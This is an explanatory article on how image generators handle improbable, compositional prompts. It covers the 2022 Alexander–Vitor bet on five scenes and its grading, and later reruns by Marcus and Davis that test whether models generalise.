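# Improbable Pictures as a Test of AI Progress: Bets, Failures and What They Show about Generalisation

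## How image generators follow a prompt, and why improbable requests became a test

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Several appeared in 2022, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion. Almost immediately, people began testing them with improbable scenes, such as a raven with a key in its mouth, an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, or a horse riding an astronaut. When the models failed, some people took this as a sign that they lacked understanding, while others saw a fault that the next version would fix. Such prompts have been an informal measure of AI progress ever since.

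The prompts "an astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut" contain the same words in a different order. OpenAI used the astronaut on horseback as a showpiece when it launched DALL-E 2, and a published criticism of image models used the reversed scene.

### From words to a picture

Image generators in 2022 usually had two main parts, a text encoder and a diffusion network. Developers trained them on very large collections of text and captioned pictures, mostly from the web.

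The text encoder cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more that also reflects the token's position. Layers of computation then mix the vectors, so that the one for "horse" comes to depend on the words around it. Both riding prompts contain the same tokens, so the encoder can distinguish them clearly only if position and mixing change the numbers enough. If the numbers were identical, the rest of the system would produce the same range of pictures for both prompts, however well it drew. In practice the numbers differ, but sometimes only slightly, because of how developers train encoders.

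The diffusion network does the drawing. Its training starts, oddly, with a finished picture and ruins it. Call the picture x₀. The training program adds random noise ε to get

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε,

where aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step number t rises. At low t the picture is nearly clean, and at the highest t it is nearly pure static. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the encoder's numbers for the caption, c, and outputs a prediction of the noise, ε̂. The program measures the error as ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖², the squared difference between the real noise and the prediction, and adjusts the network slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over an enormous number of pictures at every level of noise.

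To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static, removes some of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this, typically for some dozens of steps. Large shapes settle early and texture late, so the program settles who sits on whom while the canvas is still mostly static. At that stage the network has little to use except the prompt and the usual look of pictures with such words in their captions, where the horse is underneath.

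The prompt enters at every step, through an operation called cross-attention. The network compares each patch of the unfinished picture with each token's vector, then gives the patch a weighted mixture of the vectors. This operation does not guarantee that a property is applied to the right subject. If the vector for "lipstick" weighs heavily in the patches that are becoming the astronaut's face, the lipstick appears on the astronaut instead of the fox.

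Most systems add a further device, guidance. At each step the program runs the network once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε̂(empty) + w · (ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(empty)), with w above 1.

A higher w makes pictures match the prompt more closely and vary less. But guidance can only amplify what the encoder passed on. If the encoder's numbers represent "horse", "astronaut" and "riding" strongly but which one rides the other only weakly, a higher w makes the horse and astronaut more distinct, quite possibly still in their usual positions.

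### Image generators inside chatbots

Not every image generator used diffusion. Google's Parti, also from 2022, was autoregressive, meaning that it produced a picture as a sequence of tokens, each depending on the prompt and the tokens before it. Chatbots produce sentences in much the same way. The method suits language models because a single sequence can contain both words and pieces of pictures.

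In March 2025 OpenAI built an image generator into GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. According to *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI trained its models on online images and text together, so that they learned how pictures relate to each other as well as to words. The company said GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 different objects in one picture, while other systems struggled with about five to eight, and attributed this to "tighter binding of objects to their traits and relations". The announcement gave no figure for how often a picture came out right.

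Companies keep some details of how their newest image generators work secret. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not say whether ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, uses diffusion, autoregression or a hybrid. OpenAI was more open about the model's thinking mode, which adds reasoning and tool use to image generation. According to the company's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the system can search the web, make several images from one prompt, and develop a basic request into a more considered one before producing the final picture. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* noted that it can also double-check its output. Google's Nano Banana 2, released in February 2026, already let users set how deeply it processed a prompt before drawing, according to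 Kalinga TV's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 with real-time Web integration, 4K Image support*. OpenAI's Images 2.6, released that November, gives developers a similar "complexity" setting. Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) says it controls how much the model plans a scene before generating it, with higher levels meant for pictures with many elements or constraints.

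This changes what an odd prompt tests. Sample code in OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* has the chat model GPT-6 Astra take a request for a cat hugging an otter and call a separate image model, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, as a tool. Developers can also send the prompt straight to the image model. A chat model could turn "a horse riding an astronaut" into a much more explicit prompt, such as an astronaut on hands and knees with a horse sitting on the astronaut's back, its front hooves on the shoulders. That prompt is easier to draw from, and credit for a correct picture goes to the whole system. Two people who type the same words into ChatGPT may also be testing different things, because only paying subscribers got the outputs with thinking at launch, according to The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Images 2.0*.

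### What an improbable prompt asks for

An improbable prompt asks for a combination of familiar things that is rare or absent in the world and in training data. An astronaut riding a horse is one example, since photographs of horses, astronauts and riding are all plentiful. If the prompt instead asks for something unfamiliar, such as an obscure beetle, the model may fail merely because its training data held few pictures of it, and the failure is not evidence of whether it can combine things.

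Compositionality is the ability to build or understand a whole from its parts and the way they are combined. The two riding prompts isolate this ability because they share all their parts, so any difference between the correct pictures has to come from the combination. Binding means attaching each property or role to the right object, such as making the horse the rider and the astronaut the mount. A model can draw every part and still bind properties or roles to the wrong objects. In Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave DALL-E 2 a prompt for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table. Most of the shapes and colours appeared, and the sphere was on the cube more often than chance would predict, but the arrangement as a whole was wrong.

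Generalisation means success on cases unlike those in a model's training data, and cases can differ from that data to varying degrees. An astronaut riding a horse was itself an unlikely picture in 2022, and DALL-E 2 drew it well, so the model was already doing more than reproducing stored photographs. But a system could produce that picture by taking the standard image of a rider and changing the clothes, while no similar shortcut would produce a horse riding an astronaut.

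Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed, as opposed to whether any attempt does. Each run of a diffusion model starts from fresh random noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture every time. If a model puts the horse on top in one attempt out of four, a batch of eight will contain at least one correct picture about 90 per cent of the time, because 1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90. The model would look nearly perfect if people saw only the best of each eight, but poor if they saw one at random. OpenAI candidly labelled several of its sample pictures for GPT-4o "Best of 8", and a grid of sixteen specified objects "Best of 5", so these samples are evidence of what the model could do on a good try.

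Improbable prompts can show whether a model combines parts according to the sentence or only reproduces common scenes. Given "a horse riding an astronaut", a model that only reproduces common scenes would put the astronaut in the saddle, because pictures captioned with "riding" and "horse" nearly always show a person there. A model that follows the sentence would put the horse on top. Both would draw the same picture for "an astronaut riding a horse", so a correct picture for that prompt doesn't show which kind of model drew it.

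In practice, this inference is less reliable. A failure may come from the encoder, the drawing network or the request itself, since people have no agreed picture of how a horse would ride anything, and a human illustrator might well ask what was meant. A success is weaker evidence if the scene was in the training data, which outsiders can seldom check. Most real models probably fall between the pure copier and the free combiner. A model might place colours correctly but confuse roles, or get the roles right one time in ten, and a single picture is not enough to tell which.

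### The disagreement of 2022

The best-known wager on the subject grew out of an argument about why DALL-E 2 was failing. Alexander had asked it, without success, for a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. He guessed that "a slightly better language model would solve most of" these problems within a few months of further research. Vitor, a commenter on the blog, replied that the problem was much deeper, because such systems could not handle meaning that requires "an actual internal world model", which is roughly an internal representation of what is in a scene and how those things can relate to one another. Vitor thought language models had the same weakness and did well only when a request was vague. Vitor called a true solution "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general artificial intelligence. The cognitive scientist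 Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of current AI methods, also stressed how hard compositionality was for both kinds of model.

Alexander and Vitor turned their dispute into a bet on five prompts. Their diagnoses could both be right, since better training on language might be how a system acquires something that deserves to be called a world model. Their main disagreement was over whether ordinary progress would be enough, and how soon.

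### Image models at the end of 2026

Image generation was a novelty in 2022 and is now an everyday product. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on 4 November, reports 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the company's interface for developers. That is about 6,600 a second. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) had reported more than 3 billion a week.

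OpenAI also leads the best-known ranking, run by the platform Arena, where people see pictures from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, gives the scores for 23 to 29 November. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst came first with 1,430 points, ahead of the newer GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, which voters saw at its medium setting, with 1,414. Other companies' best models included MAI-Image-2.7 from Microsoft (1,378), Grok Imagine Image 2.0 from SpaceXAI (1,318), Nano Banana 2.1 from Google (1,305), Reve 2.1 from the startup Reve (1,302) and Seedream 5.5 from ByteDance (1,296), released only on 9 November. The scores follow the Elo system from chess. Under its standard formula, the leader's 134-point advantage over Seedream 5.5 means that voters would prefer it in about 68 of 100 comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Text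 to Image Leaderboard*, a separate table covering models up to September, also puts OpenAI on top.

As IT之家 pointed out, such votes record taste and do not test ability. A voter may well prefer an attractive picture of an astronaut riding a horse to an ugly one of a horse riding an astronaut. The rankings do give some idea of how far the field has moved. In the ranking for artistic images that Arena (2026) published on 29 November, DALL-E 3, the 2023 successor to the model that Alexander tried, came 82nd of 88. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had scheduled DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 for retirement on 12 May 2026, so anyone comparing old failures with new results now has to rely mainly on saved pictures.

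The leading models still have known weak spots. For Images 2.0, The Tech Outlook listed origami instructions, Rubik's Cubes, details on hidden, angled or reversed surfaces, and more generally tasks that need "a complete and coherent physical world model". That phrase is close to Vitor's, but the tasks are now harder than drawing a raven holding a key, since a folding guide has to show the paper correctly at every step. OpenAI has released two newer versions since the list appeared in April.

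## A three-year bet on five image prompts

The raven with a key in its mouth came from a decorating project. *A Guide To Asking Robots To Design Stained Glass Windows* describes how Alexander borrowed a friend's access to DALL-E 2 to design a twelve-part window on the virtues of rationality. For scholarship, he wanted Alexandra Elbakyan, who founded Sci-Hub, a pirate library of research papers, standing in a library with the site's mascot, the raven. DALL-E 2 put a window in the library instead of drawing the scene as stained glass, and never put a key in the bird's mouth. Other panels had similar problems. When he added a moose to a portrait of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, Brahe started to look like Santa Claus. Alexander concluded that the model couldn't separate style from subject, and that every object in a scene influenced everything else in it.

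Alexander expected these faults to go away within months, and Vitor did not. *My Bet* explains why Alexander was willing to put money on it. Marcus had twice published lists of mistakes by OpenAI's language models, and each time a newer model got most of the same questions right. Alexander extended the pattern to pictures, cheerfully calling his own reasoning "dumb pattern-completion". This led him to a more specific forecast than the bet itself, that in a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was a lot bigger, "otherwise basically no different", and able to solve all of these problems.

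### The terms

Alexander first offered Vitor a bet on the raven alone. Vitor wanted five prompts of similar complexity that stacked their parts in different ways, with three successes needed. Alexander then proposed these scenes, each in its own style:

- stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- oil painting: a man in a factory, looking at a cat in a top hat
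- digital art: a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- 3D render: an astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral, with a red basketball in hand

On 1 June 2025 they would give the prompts to the best image generator either of them could access, with Alexander choosing the generator. They would take ten images for each prompt, because DALL-E 2 made ten at a time. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander restated the rule that a prompt passed if at least one of its ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". If three prompts passed, Vitor owed Alexander $100; otherwise Alexander owed Vitor $100. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern would settle any disagreement.

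Most of the scenes contain an unusual detail, since lipstick normally goes on people, bells hang from necks, and basketballs are orange. Otherwise, the descriptions are short and contain nothing that is hard to draw. The original wording was looser than the list above. One prompt described a man looking at "a cat wearing a top hat", which a reader could, with some effort, take to mean that the man is wearing the hat.

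### A victory declared and withdrawn

DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts in June 2022. It put the lipstick meant for the fox on astronauts, and one panel merged the fox and the astronaut into a single creature. Alexander marked strictly at this point and refused to count a farmer who stood in front of a cathedral instead of inside it.

Three months later he tried newer models. Google had not opened Imagen or Parti to the public, but it let someone inside the company run his prompts. By his own marking, published on Astral Codex Ten, Imagen passed on the cat, the llama and the basketball, Parti on two prompts, and Stable Diffusion on none. Imagen would not draw people, so he replaced them all with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. He announced that he had won the three-year bet in three months, and called the result "some evidence" that larger models and normal progress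 would be enough.

His readers protested that the pictures weren't right. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, which hires people to label data and rate AI output, then had his raters look at the pictures.

Surge AI showed ten raters each picture with its prompt and asked whether the picture was accurate. Nine raters accepted the best cat picture, and seven accepted each of two others. They split evenly on the best llama picture. Some thought the object at the llama's rear was a globe, and others could not tell whether it was attached to the llama or held by the robot. In another picture the bell was on the animal's rump instead of its tail. Nobody saw lipstick on a fox. Alexander had given Imagen some credit for the lipstick, and Surge acknowledged that he might have sharper copies. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer or stood inside a cathedral, and most of the balls looked orange.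 Only the cat prompt clearly passed, so Imagen's score fell from three to one.

Surge also showed people the pictures alone and asked them to guess the prompts. This is a useful check because someone who knows that the llama should have a bell on its tail may well see one there. The guessers described the bell as around the llama's neck or hanging from its snout, and took the key in the raven picture for a cane or an umbrella. However, requiring correct guesses for a pass would be too strict, because people leave out a lot when they describe a picture. Nobody who saw a picture from the cat prompt, the only one that passed, guessed that it was set in a factory or mentioned that the robot was looking at the cat.

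Imagen's advance over DALL-E 2 looks smaller in a further comparison than in Alexander's scores of zero and three. In a blind comparison, twenty raters preferred Imagen's pictures for the raven, llama and cat prompts, but DALL-E 2's for the fox and the farmer. One rater pointed out that only DALL-E 2 had produced any foxes with lipstick.

Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait out the three years.

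### From two to five

In January 2024 Surge AI ran the prompts again on DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, this time with five raters and a full ten images per prompt. None of Midjourney's 50 images was right. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine images and the farmer in two, but failed every attempt at the other three scenes. No llama had a bell near its tail, and no raven had a key.

DALL-E 3 came close twice on the fox prompt. In one picture the fox wore red lipstick, but it floated in front of the astronaut instead of being held. In another the astronaut did hold the fox, but people who saw the picture without the prompt took the lipstick for a cherry or a tongue. DALL-E 3 finished with two prompts out of five, one fewer than Alexander needed.

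Google's Imagen 3 probably met the terms of the bet at the end of 2024. Alexander gave a set of its pictures from that December three out of five. The llama finally had a bell on its tail, but he failed the raven picture because it wasn't stained glass and the fox because it had no lipstick. Another user who tried Imagen 3 that month accepted the fox and counted four. Either score would have won the bet, but Alexander could not reach Chen for a ruling and let it run to its deadline.

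On 1 June 2025 a reader generated the final pictures with GPT-4o. All five scenes were right, and Alexander said each was a first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. The colour of the ball was still debatable, but Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and people allow for the colour of the light when they judge an object's colour.

In the table below, the grades for the first Imagen and for DALL-E 3 come from Surge's raters and the others from Alexander.

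| Scene | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in top hat | fail | pass | 9 of 10 images | pass | pass |
| Farmer with red ball | fail | fail | 2 of 10 | pass | pass |
| Llama with bell | fail | raters split 5–5 | 0 of 10 | pass | pass |
| Fox in lipstick | fail | fail | 0 of 10 | fail | pass |
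| Raven with key | fail | fail | 0 of 10 | fail | pass |

Surge used ten raters in 2022 and five in 2024, but no panel marked the GPT-4o pictures, so the perfect score depends on the judgment of Gwern and Alexander, who had money on the result. A stricter panel might have taken a point off, perhaps for the ball. But Alexander needed only three of the five pictures to pass, so he would still have won.

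### How the forecasts did

Alexander's prediction of a "few months" was wrong by every grading except his own first one. He predicted DALL-E 3's timing better than its abilities. It arrived in 2023, well within his year or two, but still failed three of the prompts. OpenAI took 33 months from the bet to release an image generator that passed all five. It had trained that generator, GPT-4o, on text and pictures together, so the model was not just a bigger DALL-E. This fits Alexander's original guess, that a better grasp of language would solve most of the problem, better than his later one about size.

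Vitor's "AI-complete" is harder to judge, because he applied it to "truly solving" the problem, which five prompts could never establish. But by accepting the bet, he predicted that the best model of mid-2025 would fail at least three of them, and it failed none. In July 2025 Vitor admitted he had been too pessimistic, but not by a lot, and pointed out that he would have won under a two-year limit. The record supports the second point, since the earliest claim of a pass after Surge's second test dates from September 2024, and the person who made it didn't post the pictures publicly.

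Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win the bet that year to Edwin Chen's satisfaction. It was one of 50 questions in Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022), a forecasting competition built around Alexander's yearly predictions. The community prediction, from 85 forecasters, was 90 per cent, but the answer was no. Alexander cites a lower figure of 62 per cent from prediction markets.

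A forecast of 90 per cent should fail one time in ten, so one failure doesn't prove that the forecasters were careless. The penalty was still large. Under a common scoring rule, which squares a forecast's distance from the outcome, a forecast of 90 per cent is penalised 0.81, compared with 0.38 for 62 per cent and 0.25 for 50 per cent. The forecasters also had to predict both how good the models would become and how strict Chen would be. Accepting one more fox would have changed the answer, and much of the anger on the markets was aimed at Chen. Surge's own forecast did better. When Surge judged in January 2024 that DALL-E 3 had failed, it said it was still confident the bet would be won by 2025.

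### What one success in ten measures

"Correct in every particular" is a strict standard for a picture, but one success in ten attempts is a lenient standard for a model. If a model gets any single image right with probability p, and the attempts are independent, a prompt passes with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

Alexander wins if three, four or five of the prompts pass, which has probability

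10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵.

For a version of the bet with a single attempt at each prompt, p replaces q in the second formula.

| Chance that one image is right | Chance that a prompt passes in ten images | Chance of winning the bet | Chance of three or more right on first tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 7% | 52% | 53% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 50% |
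| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99% |

The rule is a poor measure of reliability, because a model that gets four images out of five wrong would win the bet almost every time, and one that gets 93 out of 100 wrong would have a roughly even chance. If the bet had counted only first tries, the better of these models would have won about 6 per cent of the time.

When Alexander first claimed victory, Marcus (2022) attacked this leniency in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, remarking that no schoolchild gets ten tries at every exam question. He also objected that five prompts were too few, and that Alexander had tried several models and celebrated the best result. Trying several models makes a lucky win more likely. A model that gets one image in fifty right has about a 5 per cent chance of winning, but the chance that at least one of four such models wins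 is 17 per cent. (Marcus counted five models, but Alexander had forgotten to test Midjourney.) So three out of five from one model among four was fairly weak evidence even before Surge marked it down. In a reply that Marcus reprinted, Alexander stood by "some evidence" but accepted that Marcus had a point about how sure anyone can be after five examples.

The assumption that every image has the same chance of being right is wrong in practice. DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 images right, or 22 per cent. If every image had had that chance, the model would have been more than 99 per cent likely to win. It lost because nine of the 11 were cats in top hats. Under the rule, a model could lose with 20 correct images if they all belonged to two prompts, but win with three if each belonged to a different prompt. The score is closer to a count of the kinds of scene a model can manage than to an average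 success rate. That is partly an advantage in a test of generalisation, since extra successes on one prompt don't help a model win.

The count is crude, however, because a model with a 7 per cent chance of getting a prompt right in each image will fail in all ten nearly half the time. Its results will then look the same as those of a model that can never draw the scene. Something similar happened in 2022, when Parti got a third scene right in the eleventh image.

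Because the GPT-4o pictures were first tries, they are much stronger evidence than the bet required. A model with a 20 per cent success rate per image would get all five right only about once in 3,000 attempts. Even a model with a 55 per cent success rate would do so only about one time in twenty. So, if nobody discarded any failures, GPT-4o probably drew scenes of this kind correctly more often than not. Five pictures are too few to show whether its success rate was nearer 60 per cent or 99.

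### The argument over what winning showed

Alexander's July 2025 essay used the bet to support a general view of intelligence. By his account, critics had said that drawing such scenes correctly required real understanding and was beyond any system that only matches patterns. Image generators then learned to draw them, and he thought only their pattern-matching had improved. Language models had likewise learned to do tasks that Marcus once used as evidence against them. Alexander concluded that pattern-matching and real understanding are not fundamentally different. In his view, systems progress from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and once the patterns are as deep as those that people can match, "we call that 'real understanding'". He allowed that people are still much better at a certain kind of mental agency, but considered even that a large difference in degree. He had held a version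 of this view since 2022, when *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* put his confidence in it at close to 50-50.

The premise about what had changed is the doubtful one. A correct picture shows that GPT-4o put the lipstick on the fox, but not how. The model may have matched deeper patterns, or training may have given it something Vitor would call an internal world model, and the picture would look the same either way. Alexander could reply that these are two names for one thing, but then the bet can't be evidence for his name over Vitor's. The result does count against the narrower claim that the normal development of these systems would not get this far by 2025.

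Marcus replied the next day in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He agreed that Alexander had won and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, but he objected to the opening sentence of Alexander's essay, which described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". As Marcus reconstructed the reasoning, Alexander had bet that AI would do well on certain prompts, those prompts had something to do with compositionality, and AI now did well on them, so AI had mastered compositionality. The conclusion doesn't follow, because what is true of some cases need not be true of all. Marcus called this a motte and bailey, in which someone proves a mild claim and then declares victory on a much bolder one. He added that public prompts can end up in training data, and that a single output seldom reveals the mechanism behind it, since many mechanisms can produce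 the same output.

Marcus is right that no list of five prompts could establish mastery, but his own evidence has a similar weakness. He asked GPT-4o four times for a row of five peculiar characters on a stage, and it made mistakes every time. A model that succeeds half the time would still fail four times in a row once in 16, and it would almost certainly pass under Alexander's rule of ten images. Marcus also went looking for failures and found half a dozen in under an hour. That is good evidence that failures were easy to find, but we can't infer much from it about how often ordinary requests went wrong.

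Alexander's own essay includes a failure. Near the end, he asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under one arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about Alexander's victory, while a raven on the fox's shoulder held a key in its mouth. Apart from the newspaper, the prompt mostly combined scenes that the model had just drawn correctly one at a time, but the model could not quite put them together. It put the raven on a "shoulder" almost an arm's length from the fox's neck.

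This troubled Alexander more than the title of his victory essay suggests. He wrote that a smart human can complete an arbitrarily complicated prompt, so perhaps people still understand in some sense while AI only matches patterns. He preferred an explanation based on working memory, in which GPT-4o is like a person who hears a long request once and has to draw it from memory. He compared this with arithmetic, where models, much like people, could multiply two-digit numbers "in their head" but not three-digit ones. He admitted that he couldn't prove any of this, and that it was odd to blame memory when the model can access the prompt the whole time. He expected the problem to go away once a system could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue.

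His explanation can be tested. If he is right, planning and checking should help far more with long prompts than with short ones. But the errors could also arise without any special limit on memory, because a small chance of error on each detail adds up as the details multiply. The comparison with people also needs some care, because a human illustrator copes with a long brief by sketching, rubbing out and rereading, while GPT-4o had to produce the fox without doing any of that.

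### The prediction for the end of 2027

Marcus ended his reply by predicting that clear counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limitations inherent in large language models. He invited Alexander to bet on it.

He proposed no terms, though the result would depend heavily on them. If a prompt counts as a counterexample when even one of ten images is wrong, a model that gets each image right 90 per cent of the time will fail on 65 per cent of prompts. Under the 2022 rule, the same model would pass practically all of them. A fair version would also have to limit the length of the prompts and the time Marcus could spend searching, because he could defeat almost any system and most illustrators by adding more characters to the scene.

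Alexander replied a few days later in *Open Thread 390* but did not take up the offer. He said that his passage on the failed fox had already answered all of Marcus's objections except the one about training data, and that GPT-4o also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. In 2022, Marcus had offered to bet that he would quickly find many errors in GPT-4, and Alexander had declined because he expected the same thing. Marcus called that offer a "sucker bet" in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* and thought Alexander wise to refuse it. The two have trouble finding a bet because they largely agree about what the current model will get wrong. Their dispute is over whether the next few models will keep making such errors, and a bet on that would need prompts that nobody has written yet.

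In the same thread, Alexander reported that Vitor had conceded, and apologised to him. Alexander had changed the terms to suit the models' limitations, declared victory, retracted it and declared it again, all without consulting Vitor. Vitor still thought that compositionality was a main weakness of current systems and that the five prompts had been a bit too easy.

Marcus has a bet that runs to the end of 2027, but it won't settle whether odd pictures are still easy to get wrong. He and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, have bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by then. They took the tasks from Marcus's essays on artificial general intelligence. If AI can do eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000.

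With about a year left in the bet, casual testers have moved on to harder scenes. In April 2026 a Twitter user suggested to the programmer Simon Willison that people now needed to stack their favourite tests. Willison (2026) shared the picture that ChatGPT Images 2.0 had made for this user, in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The model added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS" and gave the astronaut prehensile toes.

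## Hand-picked picture failures and what happened when they were rerun

Bets about pictures are rare. Far more often, someone types an odd prompt, gets a wrong picture and posts it. Such a post shows that a model can make that mistake, and it may suggest a cause, but it doesn't show how often the mistake happens. Critics have published many of these failures since 2022. A few later tried the same prompts on newer models, and those reruns are more informative than the original failures.

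### Fourteen prompts for DALL-E 2

In April 2022, soon after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) reported on fourteen prompts, with ten images for each, in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*. Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson are computer scientists at New York University and the University of Texas, respectively. They and Marcus aimed the prompts at weaknesses they suspected. They also tried three candidate prompts in Google's image search to see how easily it found matching pictures, and as a result dropped two and changed the third.

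Five of the fourteen prompts produced at least one correct image, but none produced correct images in all ten attempts. Going by the comments on each batch, about 11 of the 140 images were right, and roughly half of those showed the same scene, a couple in evening dress caught in the rain without umbrellas. It is fair to report the result either as five prompts in fourteen or as about one image in thirteen.

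The model had the most trouble with relations between things. One prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every image contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but none got more than one of the relations right. For "An old man is talking to his parents", the model never drew two people older than the man. It did better on a man under a maple tree in New England in January. It drew the tree bare, a detail the testers had thought might be hard.

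Marcus and colleagues argued that the right measure of success depends on the use. An artist who picks from ten candidates needs only one good picture, while a system that people trust with their safety has to meet a much higher standard. They also noted that nobody outside OpenAI could judge generalisation properly, because the company had not released details of its training set. They published every prompt and reported on every batch, so their trial gives a success rate, but only for fourteen prompts they had deliberately made difficult.

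### A horse riding an astronaut

Google announced Imagen the following month and credited it with a "deep level of language understanding". But Marcus pointed out in *Horse rides astronaut* (2022) that all four Imagen pictures for a horse riding an astronaut in Google's own paper were wrong. He compared the prompt to the old newspaper joke that "man bites dog" is news because it hardly ever happens.

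People on Twitter offered several excuses. The AI researcher Joscha Bach joked that Imagen had the wrong training set. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, suggested that the model had enough common sense to reject the idea. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, reworded the request, and Imagen drew the horse on top.

Marcus accepted that the new picture showed someone familiar with the system could get it to draw this scene. But he thought Imagen almost certainly didn't understand the sentence, because it could draw the scene and yet failed to do so when someone asked for it in plain English. He even suspected that it had drawn an astronaut riding a horse by something closer to keyword matching than to grammar. Davis told him by email that trying prompts until one works may be acceptable when a person is there to do it, but "won't cut the mustard for reliable AI".

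The distinction is a good one and applies to most of the later cases too, but the diagnosis is less certain. Marcus wrote that the failure could "only have one explanation", that the system did not understand the prompt. The original wording might instead have conveyed who rides whom, but too weakly to outweigh the usual look of such pictures, and the more explicit prompt may have conveyed it strongly enough. Marcus acknowledged that Google had not let him try Imagen, and described his method as "science from the tea leaves".

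Marcus returned to the prompt for a horse riding an astronaut after DALL-E 3 came out. He added a bowl of cherries to avoid repeating a famous request word for word, and his one attempt did not show a horse riding an astronaut. Someone else got Google's Gemini to draw the scene, but only after several rounds of further prompting, and in only one picture out of three.

In June 2025 Marcus tested Imagen 4, which Google called its best image model yet. He found its lettering much better than before, but it failed the horse prompt four times out of four. As with his test of five characters on a stage, four failures in a row can't rule out that the model succeeds about half the time. He also asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, choosing new words in case OpenAI had trained on the old ones. ChatGPT drew the tree growing out of the monkey, then described the mistake correctly in text but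 repeated it in its next picture.

By April 2026 the reversed scene was only one layer of a harder one, a horse on an astronaut on a pelican on a bicycle. The prompt, which Willison published, helped the model by saying that the characters "all just manage to balance on top of each other", which makes the vertical order hard to miss. ChatGPT Images 2.0 added a police car, a slice of pizza, a can and a cowboy hat that nobody had requested. The picture proves that the model could put a horse on an astronaut, but not that it could do so dependably, because there is no count of attempts.

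### Davis's seventeen prompts

A more systematic rerun used 17 prompts about the parts of things. Ten came from Davis's *DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts* (2022), including a rabbit with four ears and an airplane with eagles' wings. The other seven came from Marcus's *Form, function, and the giant gulf* (2022). Marcus had become dissatisfied with impossible scenes because there is no fact about what the correct picture looks like and the same arguments keep recurring. He wanted tasks with clearer answers, such as sketching a bicycle and labelling the parts that roll on the ground. Stable Diffusion did badly on these. He asked it for a person with "the parts that hold things" in purple, and got one marginal success in nine further tries.

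Davis (2024), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, gave all seventeen prompts to ChatGPT, which then passed such requests to DALL-E 3. When a picture was wrong, he explained the problem and asked again, for up to three attempts in most cases. The rabbit that should have had four ears had two in all three attempts, and they got larger each time. Marcus and Davis (2024) judged the results only slightly better than those of 2022. They thought that a robust link between language and the visual world might require "altogether new approaches to learning language".

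Eight months later, most of the prompts worked. Davis's 2025 report of the same name covers the same 17 prompts, using the image generator OpenAI built into GPT-4o. Of the 11 that had failed in November 2024, four failed again. Most of the successes came on the first try, but a rabbit with human ears took two attempts and a violin with flat metal strips for strings took three.

The figure of 11 is slightly uncertain. Marcus and Davis originally counted 13 failures, and Davis's notes record some close calls. For instance, a gold airplane with purple wings passed on the third attempt only if its tail stabilisers counted as wings. The improvement is clear on either count, since at least seven prompts went from failing to passing and none went the other way. If the two systems were equally good, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the chance of all seven being improvements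 would be 1 in 128.

Luck can also enter through the choice of prompts. People often keep a prompt because a model failed on it, and some of those failures are just bad luck, so a rerun will tend to go better even if the models haven't improved. But that effect should already have appeared in the 2024 rerun, so it can't explain much of the jump in 2025. Training on the published prompts is harder to rule out as an explanation.

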